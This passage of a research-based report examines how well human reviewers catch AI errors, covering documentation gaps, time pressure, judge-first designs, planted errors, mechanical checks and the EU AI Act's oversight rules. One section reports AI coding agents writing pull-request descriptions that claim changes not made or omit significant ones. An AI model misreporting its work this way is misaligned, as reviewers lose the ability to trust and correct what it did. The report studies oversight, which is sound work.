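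Reviewers can also adopt an AI's reasons as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts study a policy question with an AI agent. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

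Both options in that experiment were always defensible, so nobody accepted a wrong answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues also cannot say whether the arguments persuaded people or people just went along. But if an employer asks reviewers to write down their reasons as proof that they thought for themselves, the reviewers may repeat the AI's reasons.

### Less time and more explanation

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same amount of time, so they cannot show whether explanations help more or less when time is short. Haduong and Smith's experiment on fake hotel reviews varied both time pressure and explanations. The deadline made people noticeably worse at using good advice only when they also saw an explanation. These explanations offered little that people could verify.

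For a cited passage, there is reason to expect the opposite. Suppose the clerk needs 45 seconds to open the annual report and find the right line, and a citation removes that step. Under Lijo's search formula, with errors that take one minute of actual checking to find on average, the citation has these effects:

| Time per field | Errors found without the citation | Errors found with it |
|---|---|---|
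| 2 minutes | 71% | 86% |
| 40 seconds | None, except figures that look odd | 49% |

A citation helps a hurried clerk much more than one with time to spare, because searching for the source would otherwise use up all of their time. This assumes the clerk spends the saved time on checking, but someone with 600 fields to confirm may prefer to finish earlier.

The court experiment allowed ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have four on average. The reported savings imply that students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement without the assistant and 37 seconds with it, or 5.8 and 4.3 minutes for all seven requirements. In four minutes, students with the assistant would have almost finished, while those without it would have reached only the fifth requirement. The experiment's software marked any requirement that a student had not reached as satisfied.

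## What goes wrong when an AI system is poorly documented?

The software in the court experiment marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. Students could not have learned this from an explanation of any single recommendation, because it is a fact about the whole system. Reviewers usually have to learn such facts from the system's documentation.

Documentation comes in several forms. A model card describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits, and a datasheet does the same for a dataset. A system card covers a whole product, often including its safety tests. Suppliers also provide instructions for use to the organisations that buy their systems.

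Much of this does not help someone checking an output. The clerk cannot do anything with the number of chips used in training, although a regulator might. The table lists five kinds of information that could change what the clerk does.

| Information | Example from the clerk's system | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by type of case | 30% of figures from restated accounts are wrong, and 2% of the rest | Check restated accounts first |
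| Known failures | The system often copies from the neighbouring column | Look at the column heading |
| Inputs the system does not see | It reads the annual report but not later corrections | Look for corrections |
| Intended use | The supplier tested it only on reports in English | Extract figures from other reports by hand |
| Version changes | The latest version converts foreign currencies | Check the currency and exchange rate |

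### A risk score that leaves out the morning's blood test

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's chance of needing intensive care. The system reads diagnoses and vital signs continuously, but it collects blood results only at midnight, and the instructions do not mention this.

At ten in the morning, a doctor reviews a patient whom the system rates as low risk. The doctor has just seen a worrying blood result from eight o'clock and assumes the rating already takes it into account, so they leave the patient on an ordinary ward.

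Suppose 2% of patients with a low rating later need intensive care, and that this blood result is six times as common among them as among the others. If the result adds information that the system did not already have, the odds that the patient will need intensive care are

(0.02 / 0.98) × 6 = 0.12

which is a chance of about 11%. The doctor still believes it is 2%, because they think the score already includes the result.

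This doctor read the score correctly and understood the blood test. More time with the patient's file would not have helped unless the file showed the midnight cut-off. Conversely, if the system had used the result and the doctor thought it had not, the doctor would have counted the same evidence twice and overestimated the risk. A sentence in the instructions stating the cut-off could prevent both errors.

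### What pathologists and call workers wanted to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. When first introduced to the system, the pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do well, and whether it tended to be strict or lenient, as well as the reasons for individual predictions. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

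*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same group's attempt to supply that information. Standard accuracy measures were of little use because the pathologists did not know how their own accuracy compared with the AI's on each type of case, so they could not tell when to prefer its answer. The advice they found most useful was to consider the AI's answer carefully if it chose grade group 1 when they were unsure whether a cancer was group 1 or the more serious group 2, because pathologists tend to grade these cases too high.

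The pathologists also wanted to know how the AI handled difficult cases such as crushed tissue. The developers could not tell them at first, because they had labelled their images by cancer grade and not by these features. A gap in the documentation can therefore mean that nobody has taken the relevant measurement. Other knowledge existed but was scattered among the engineers, such as the fact that the AI could mark half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which a pathologist would never do.

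Twenty pathologists later used the materials in a trial, where they graded more accurately and faster with the AI than without it. Everyone received the materials, so the trial cannot show how much the materials contributed to the improvement.

The call workers in Allegheny County had less information about the county's risk score. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors who used it. Workers had to work out how the score behaved from their own experience and from each other.

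Repeated reports about a family can raise its score. Parents in a dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and workers looked for signs of this before treating a string of reports as evidence of danger. A worker who did not know how repeated reports affected the score might count them twice, once in the score and once in their own judgement.

These interviews support De-Arteaga and colleagues' earlier suggestion that workers caught bad scores by comparing them with other information. The interviews do not measure how many mistakes the guesswork caused. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes designing training materials with workers at the same agency, but the researchers did not plan to put those materials into use.

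### Telling people where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short notes about an AI's weak spots. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds, with 30 items each. A third worked alone. The others saw answers from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and half of that group also saw a note on ten of the items, such as a warning that the AI was right only 20% of the time on items of that type.

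The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but only two of the five items in one weak group and one of the five in the other.

On hotel reviews, people with the AI and the notes were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and on birds they were 8 points more accurate. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. People who had the AI without notes fell in between on reviews and birds, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from either group's. So the experiment does not show that adding notes to the AI's answers raised overall accuracy.

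The notes helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people working alone. People who also saw the notes did not, because they could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew to look.

Notes did not help people with the hotel reviews that the AI usually got wrong. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who knew that the AI was right about these reviews 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by reversing its answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override it. The AI's error rate gave them reason to doubt its answer, but they had no way of their own to recognise a fake review.

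People also needed practice using the notes. On the hotel reviews, those with notes started at about the same accuracy as those without and improved by roughly 18 points over the 30 items. A busy reviewer may therefore not benefit from new documentation straight away.

The notes appeared beside the items they were about, which is much more convenient than looking them up in a manual. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes another experiment that gave people information about the situation as they worked. Researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and people who knew more about the conditions affecting the decision were better at judging when to follow its advice.

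Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had people work out an AI's weaknesses from examples. The questions were about Wikipedia passages, and the simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine examples with feedback and wrote down a lesson from each. For each of 15 new questions, they could then give their own answer or hand the question to the AI without first seeing its answer.

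Only 25 of the 50 people drew the right lessons. Some of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. People with the right lessons averaged 62.8, and those with wrong ones averaged 53.5. Those who drew the right lessons may have been more capable or careful, so the difference does not measure the benefit of knowing the lessons.

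The 50 people who had lessons averaged 58.2 overall. Another 50 who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers averaged 57.6. Teaching made people better at choosing when to answer for themselves, but they still left the AI many questions that it got wrong.

Real systems are also harder to describe than this one. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a real model for the same task and found only a few small groups of questions where it did badly. If a system's errors are scattered, its developer may have no weak spots to list. Cabrera and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people worked best with systems whose errors were predictable and easy to describe.

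### What people make of a single accuracy figure

Suppliers often give one accuracy figure for the whole system. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that a model's stated accuracy significantly affected people's trust in it, but the effect faded quickly once they had seen the model at work. A published figure may therefore matter most to new reviewers and to those who never find out whether the outputs they accepted were right.

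People may also trust a system more just because it comes with an accuracy figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found, in an experiment on spotting deception, that people trusted the AI's predictions more when they saw its accuracy, even if that accuracy was only 50%, which is no better than chance when choosing between two equally likely answers. When the researchers explained the 50% in terms of frequency, people responded almost as if they had seen no figure.

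In a later study on detecting deception, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), however, guidelines about the model and a statement of its accuracy did not significantly increase trust. Both results concern trust in the system, not whether people caught more of its mistakes.

### Why this should matter more when time is short

No published experiment seems to have varied both the documentation and the time available, so the claim that poor documentation does more harm under time pressure is an inference. Cabrera's team recorded how long people took, but the times varied too much to use, probably because online workers take breaks. In Mozannar's experiment, people who had learned the right lessons spent about 32 seconds on each question and the others spent about 41, but those who had learned them may have been quicker anyway.

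A calculation supports the inference. Suppose the clerk has 200 fields with ten errors, six of them in 20 fields from restated accounts. The table uses Lijo's search formula and assumes that errors take one minute to find on average. The clerk divides the time equally without a note on restated accounts, but with the note divides it to find the most errors.

| Time for 200 fields | Errors found without the note | Errors found with the note |
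|---|---|---|
| 400 minutes | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 40 minutes | 1.8 | 5.2 |

The note adds little for a clerk who has all day, because they will check the restated accounts anyway. With only 40 minutes, a clerk can use the note to spend two minutes on each of the 20 risky fields and skip the rest, which finds almost three times as many errors as spending 12 seconds on every field. The advantage would be smaller if the system's errors were spread more evenly across the fields.

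### When the system changes and the reviewer does not know

Reviewers can learn how a system tends to behave without documentation if they work with it long enough, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that developers should consider whether a new version still fits what users have learned to expect from the old one.

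Suppose the clerk has 40 minutes and has learned to check only the restated accounts. With the old version, they find 5.2 of the ten errors and miss 4.8. The supplier then releases a version that makes six errors in 200 fields. One is in the restated accounts, and the other five are in 20 fields from companies that report in a foreign currency. If the clerk does not know this, they will keep checking the restated accounts, find 0.9 errors and miss 5.1. Slightly more errors then reach the database, even though the AI makes 40% fewer.

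If the clerk read in a change log that they should check foreign currencies instead, they would find 4.3 of the six errors on average. If the supplier left the old advice in place, a clerk who followed it would look in the wrong accounts.

### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford University and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face analysed 32,111 model cards, which document AI models, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the amount of useful information varied. Developers were more likely to fill in the section on training than those on limitations and evaluation, which a reviewer would need most.

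The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of these models rose moderately afterwards. That suggests people consult the cards when they choose a model, but it does not show that the cards help anyone check its outputs.

The largest developers publish less than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, partly because of new companies and a revised list of disclosures, but most companies that appeared in both years also scored lower. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

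A high score on the index would not necessarily help the clerk, because the index counts disclosures about water use and an organisation chart as well as a change log and documentation on responsible use. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. This gap affects reviewers directly, because a model may do well on questions it was trained on, so its published accuracy can be too high for new cases.

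Most reviewers also use a product that another company has built on one of these models. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 AI agents available at the end of 2025. They found no public information for 17% of the entries overall, and for 56% (135 of 240) of the entries on safety, testing and social impact. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

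A card for the underlying model does not fill this gap, because an agent's mistakes also depend on its tools, memory and instructions. Agents that businesses set up for their own work had the largest share of missing safety information, 66%. Staufer and colleagues point out that the supplier of such an agent cannot foresee every use, while the business cannot inspect the model. Neither can therefore write complete documentation alone. The index covers only public information, so some customers may receive more privately.

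### Descriptions that do not match the code

Documentation can also be wrong. When a coding agent proposes a change to a program, it usually submits a pull request with the changed code and a written description. The description covers one output and doesn't document the agent, but it stays in the project's records after a developer accepts the change, and other developers may later use it to understand the program.

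Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They automatically scored each one by comparing the description's length with the size of the change, the files it mentioned with the files that had changed, and its wording with the type of task. The score marked 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched. The share ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

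The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45%, the description included a change the agent had not made, and in 22%, it left out a significant change. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since a reviewer can check for a change mentioned in the description but has no reason to look for one it leaves out.

Reviewers accepted 28% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which accounts for more than half of the mismatches. Reviewers accepted only 3% of those, but some were probably unfinished work that anyone would reject, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The gap is therefore weak evidence that reviewers usually notice the problem. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the reported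 figures are about 62% and 82%.

Accepted changes whose descriptions didn't match them took an average of 55.8 hours to approve, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. But no agent's mismatched changes averaged more than 39 hours, so a few very slow cases may explain much of the difference.

The 1.7% is also uncertain. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the score flagged only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were not clear mismatches.

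*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On one measure of how closely descriptions match the code in meaning, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 and people's averaged 0.93. The two findings are compatible because most descriptions can fit the code well while a few are seriously wrong, and a description with a false claim that a test was added can still resemble the rest of the change. A developer with 20 pull requests to review cannot use a good average to tell which descriptions to distrust.

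### What European law will require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the human oversight measures required by Article 14, and any changes the supplier has planned. Suppliers have to describe the input data, and the system's performance for particular groups, only "when appropriate".

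That would include most of what the doctor and the clerk needed. But the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and Article 13 does not require that organisation to pass them on to the person who checks the outputs. The rules also apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. These include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not a company's, so the rules probably would not cover the insurer's system.

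The Act originally required these duties to start in August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone the start to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and consumer credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Documents too long to use

Article 13 requires instructions to be both concise and complete, which is difficult. A 100-page document with 400 words a page takes almost three hours to read at 240 words a minute. In that time the clerk could check more than 80 fields at two minutes each. If the supplier releases a new version every month, the clerk will probably stop reading.

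Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only failures that are common or serious, in words that are easy to remember, and telling people what to do about them. They based this on earlier research into alert fatigue and information overload, including the apartment-price experiment. They did not test short descriptions against long ones.

Cai and colleagues gave their pathologists a full set of slides at the start and a short summary in each of the eight weeks that followed. An employer could do something similar by giving the complete documentation to the people who choose and test the system, and one page to reviewers.

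A short note about where an AI fails can mislead people about the cases it leaves out. Cabrera's participants seemed to rely more on the AI for items without a warning, which was sensible because it was right about 95% of those. The clerk might likewise stop checking ordinary accounts after reading that restated ones are the problem. With 180 fields a day from ordinary accounts and a 2% error rate, that would let through about four errors a day, so the note should give that rate too.

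## Which changes to the review process work, and what do they cost?

A short note about restated accounts changes where the clerk looks, and a cited passage makes each check quicker. An employer can also change the order of the steps, the time for each case, what reviewers earn for catching errors, and how much of the checking people do. Researchers have tested several of these changes, and most help people catch more of the AI's errors. But people also reject more good advice, which can cancel the gain across all cases.

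### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

When the AI fills in a field before the clerk opens the report, the clerk starts from its figure. Psychologists call this pull towards a first number or answer "anchoring". The obvious remedy is to have the clerk answer before seeing the AI's figure.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

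| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Extra step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra step more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but made no significant difference across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with the extra step. If those figures are accurate and every mistake does equal harm, the extra step is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the extra step would lower accuracy by almost four points. The five-point drop from 72% to 67% is a rough estimate from rounded averages, so the real threshold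 could be quite different.

The experiment also does not show that judging first is better than the other two designs. The table pools all three, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. An employer could easily impose a 30-second wait, but over 600 fields it would take five hours.

Participants found the designs with an extra step more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. An employer who picks the software version reviewers prefer may therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through. The extra step also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, their scores on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's scores rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

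Making a judgement before seeing the AI's helps only if the reviewer sticks to it when the AI disagrees. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in one case out of three. Half of the participants gave their rating before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first.

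In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who gave a rating before seeing the AI's were right. After they saw the AI's rating, only 43.2% gave the right final rating. In the group that saw the AI's rating first, 34.2% gave the right final rating, which was not significantly different from 43.2%.

Few participants simply adopted the AI's error. By subtraction from the reported counts, the final ratings were:

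| Rating after seeing the AI's error | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 32 | 26 |
| Medium | 32 | 35 |
| Same as the AI | 10 | 15 |

Many people settled on a rating between their own and the AI's, including at least seven whose own rating had been right. A count of accepted errors would miss this harm because these people rejected the AI's rating.

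A second experiment used 260 people and nine cases, and the AI's rating was wrong in three of them. First judgements were again more accurate when people had not seen the AI's error, but this advantage had almost vanished by the final ratings. Of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating, 31.3% got all of those three cases right in the end, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person decide first, the AI then give a second opinion, and someone else examine the cases where the two disagree. This keeps the first judgement from being overwritten, but it needs a second person, and the first still does all the original work. The insurer would have to pay the clerk to extract every figure by hand.

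Working alone first may be the worst choice when time is very short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. Participants could use a chatbot in the first third of the time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources.

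| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With thirty minutes, those who got it at the end did better, but no two groups differed significantly. People who had the chatbot throughout the thirty-minute session also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

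This is indirect evidence about review, because participants had no AI output to approve and the researchers planted no errors. It also seems to conflict with the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, where answering first limited the rise in overreliance under a timer. The tasks may explain the difference, because Swaroop's participants could solve a puzzle in about a minute, but few people can read seven documents and write a good essay in ten minutes. Reviewers who judge first need enough time to reach a judgement, so the method suits the clerk's single revenue figure better than a twenty-step credit report.

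### More time for the cases where the AI is unsure

Reviewers with a fixed amount of time can spend more of it on outputs that are likely to be wrong. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first tested whether extra time weakens anchoring on the AI's answer. They trained 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course and told them the AI was 85% accurate. Participants then made 36 predictions with the AI's answer in view and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each.

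The researchers reversed correct AI predictions in eight cases that participants should have been able to judge. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time regardless of the time limit. The reported accuracy implies that the AI was also wrong in seven of those 28, so extra time did little to help participants catch errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise.

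Rastogi and colleagues then worked out a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time. Every output where the AI is confident gets the minimum time, and the outputs where it is unsure share the rest equally. If T is the total time, N the number of cases, and s the share where the AI is unsure, the times satisfy

s × t(unsure) + (1 − s) × t(confident) = T / N

Suppose the clerk has 60 minutes for 20 credit reports and the AI is unsure about five of them. If the clerk spends the minimum of one minute on each of the other 15, 45 minutes remain for the five doubtful reports, or nine minutes each.

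Suppose 40% of the doubtful reports and 4% of the confident ones contain an error, for an expected total of 2.6 errors. If errors take an average of three minutes to find, the gain under Lijo's search formula depends heavily on whether the AI's confidence predicts which reports contain errors.

| | Errors found, 3 minutes each | Errors found, 9 minutes or 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful reports really are riskier | 1.6 of 2.6 | 2.1 of 2.6 |
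| Both groups are equally risky | 1.6 of 2.6 | 1.2 of 2.6 |

The rule finds about a quarter more errors in the first case and about 30% fewer in the second. An employer should therefore compare the AI's confidence with its record before using that confidence to set the clerk's schedule. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping a minimum time above zero in case the AI's confidence is unreliable.

Their proof that the rule is the best possible also assumes that longer review never improves decisions on the confident outputs. That could be true if people with time to spare second-guess and abandon right answers, but the clerk in this example finds more errors with every extra minute. The best division here is therefore slightly less extreme, at about 8.2 and 1.3 minutes.

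In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule with 479 participants, who had three facts about each student that the AI lacked. Groups that followed the rule had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. One of these groups also saw a label showing whether confidence was low or high. Other groups had the same average time, either divided equally or assigned at random.

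When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people with the rule and the label were right 43.8% of the time. People with the rule but no label were right 37.5% of the time, hardly more than people given equal time (36.4%) or random time (36.2%). So the extra seconds helped little unless people knew why they had them. No group saw the label without the rule, so the label alone might account for most of the improvement.

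Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all four groups, and people without any AI scored 61.9%. The rule took no extra time, but it did not improve decisions overall. People who followed the rule without the label also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending so long on the AI's weakest predictions made it seem worse than it was.

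### Pay and immediate feedback

Paying reviewers for accuracy can make it more worthwhile to check the AI's answers, and feedback shows them when they have trusted the AI too much. In a third study, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether their answer was correct.

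| When people consulted the chatbot | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |

People with pay and feedback became much better at telling right advice from wrong, with d′ rising from about 0.3 to 1.2 if a rejection counts as an objection. They also followed more good advice, so they had not become more suspicious in general. Of the remedies tested directly, this one has the clearest gain without reducing how much good advice people follow. However, people with pay and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

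Part of the improvement had nothing to do with the chatbot. On a problem that everyone had to solve alone, 64.2% of people with pay and feedback were right, compared with 42.4% of the others. The first group may have tried harder, or learned from the feedback that the obvious answer was usually wrong.

Shaw and Nave always offered the pay and the feedback together, so the effect of each is unknown. Beck's small bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for accuracy asked for AI advice less often and gave more accurate answers. They were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI, which matters when a reviewer should pass a difficult case to a colleague instead of guessing.

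Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. The researchers knew the answer to every problem, but the insurer needs the clerk to check the revenue figure because it doesn't know the right one. The insurer could have a second person recheck a sample of fields each day, though the clerk would get the feedback later and only on the sampled fields.

### Planting errors

An employer can test reviewers by deliberately putting known errors in the queue. Airports do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the image was a test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes the same for people who oversee AI agents. If a reviewer misses several planted errors, the employer could give them a break, different work or more training.

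Planting errors could help in three ways. It makes errors more common, which should weaken the prevalence effect. It lets the employer measure how many errors a reviewer catches. It also allows immediate feedback and a bonus that depends on the reviewer's own effort.

Suppose the insurer adds ten fields with planted errors to the 200 real fields a clerk checks each day, 1% of which are wrong. The clerk then sees about 12 errors in 210 fields instead of two in 200. At two minutes a field, checking the planted fields takes 20 minutes a day.

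The effect on pay is much larger. In the earlier example, where the clerk's effort for each check is valued at €0.40, a €50 bonus for every correct field would cost the insurer almost €10,000 a day. If the insurer paid a bonus only for planted errors, it would have to be €10.50 for each one caught. The clerk would catch about eight a day, for a total of €84. Yin and colleagues use this method to avoid the rising payments in their proof.

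Measuring the clerk's catch rate takes longer. If the clerk catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With ten planted errors a day, it would take about five weeks to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors but report no trial of how many more real errors reviewers catch as a result. The nearest evidence comes from visual search, where Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets after the feedback stopped. Only 13.6% of testers refused Anthropic's planted dangerous command, which shows that a planted error can reveal careless review, but each tester saw only one such error.

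Planting errors works only if they resemble real ones. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required knowing the rules. An insurer that plants swapped digits will therefore overestimate how well its clerks catch errors. Clerks may also learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this. They also warn that employers may monitor and rank reviewers using a record meant to support them.

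### Limits on workload

Limits on how much one person reviews are less well supported than the other remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, but these are also proposals. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, spreading 50 biographies over short sessions did not significantly reduce overreliance. In the records that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when each visit produced more of them, but the number of patients made no difference. This supports limiting pointless warnings more than limiting cases.

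A limit's effect also depends on what happens to the outputs above it. For example, the clerk has 400 minutes a day to review 600 fields, 15 of which are wrong.

| | Errors that reach the database each day |
|---|---|
| No limit, 40 seconds per field | 7.7 |
| Limit of 200 fields, the rest wait | 0.7 |
| Limit of 200 fields, the rest go through unchecked | 10.7 |

If the 400 fields above the clerk's daily limit wait, the database receives only a third of the new data each day, and the backlog grows until the insurer hires two more clerks. If those fields go through unchecked, the database becomes less accurate, even though the clerk checks the rest more carefully. An employer who sets a limit therefore has to accept delay, pay for more staff or use the AI less.

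### Letting a machine do the checking

Some checks need no human judgement. A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a balance sheet adds up, or that a figure appears in the annual report under the heading 2025, and it checks the six hundredth field as thoroughly as the first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such checks to supplement human review. The court assistant that Worledge and colleagues built already uses one to discard quotations that do not appear in the case file.

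When a mathematical proof is written as code, a proof checker can examine every step and reject the proof if any step does not follow, so a mathematician can know that a long argument is valid without reading it. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers produced by an AI model. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of them came with such code.

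The mathematician still has to read the statement that the code proves, because a checker will accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, such as one whose definitions leave out the difficult cases. But comparing two statements usually takes far less time than following a long proof, and it doesn't get harder as the proof gets longer. The clerk's twenty-step chain would be much safer if a program could check most of the steps.

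Mechanical checks require someone to write the formal proof, the test or the rule, and more than half of OpenAI's papers came without checkable code. Many outputs have no mechanical check. For example, a program can confirm that the insurer's formula gives a credit limit of €2 million, but not that lending on those terms is wise.

A mechanical check can change what the human reviewer does next. In the earlier example, 5% of outputs are wrong, a human check takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error creates 600 minutes of work. In 200 outputs, the reviewer finds eight of the ten errors. If a program removes six errors first, the error rate falls to 2%. A human check then saves 9.6 minutes on average, less than the 20 minutes it takes, so a sensible reviewer skips it and all four remaining errors get through.

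| 200 outputs | Human review only | Program, then no human review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 2 | 4 |
| Time spent on human review | 4,000 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Later work caused by errors | 1,200 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Total | 5,200 minutes | 2,400 minutes |

The insurer saves more than half of the review time, but twice as many errors get through. That would be a bad trade-off if one of the four errors could bankrupt a customer. In that case, the insurer would do better to use the saved time to have people review the outputs where an error would do the most harm.

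### Should the law require a human reviewer?

Lawmakers must decide whether to require human review before anyone knows how well it works in a particular office. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and that much of the other work is conceptual. Almost all the experiments on the remedies above used online participants, whose decisions could not affect colleagues, customers or their own careers.

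Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supplier must enable those people to understand what the system can and cannot do, to override it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Like Article 13, it now applies from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and consumer credit, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

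Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They question how it divides responsibility. The supplier has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, while Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose competent overseers. But the bias occurs in that organisation, which also decides how many cases each person reviews.

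The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a court would have to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which for many decisions nobody can know. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that suppliers and users have to consider it.

Making reviewers aware of possible errors seems a weak remedy on its own. Skitka told students that the flight aid could be wrong, and Lyell and colleagues told medical students to check every warning. Both groups still followed many wrong recommendations.

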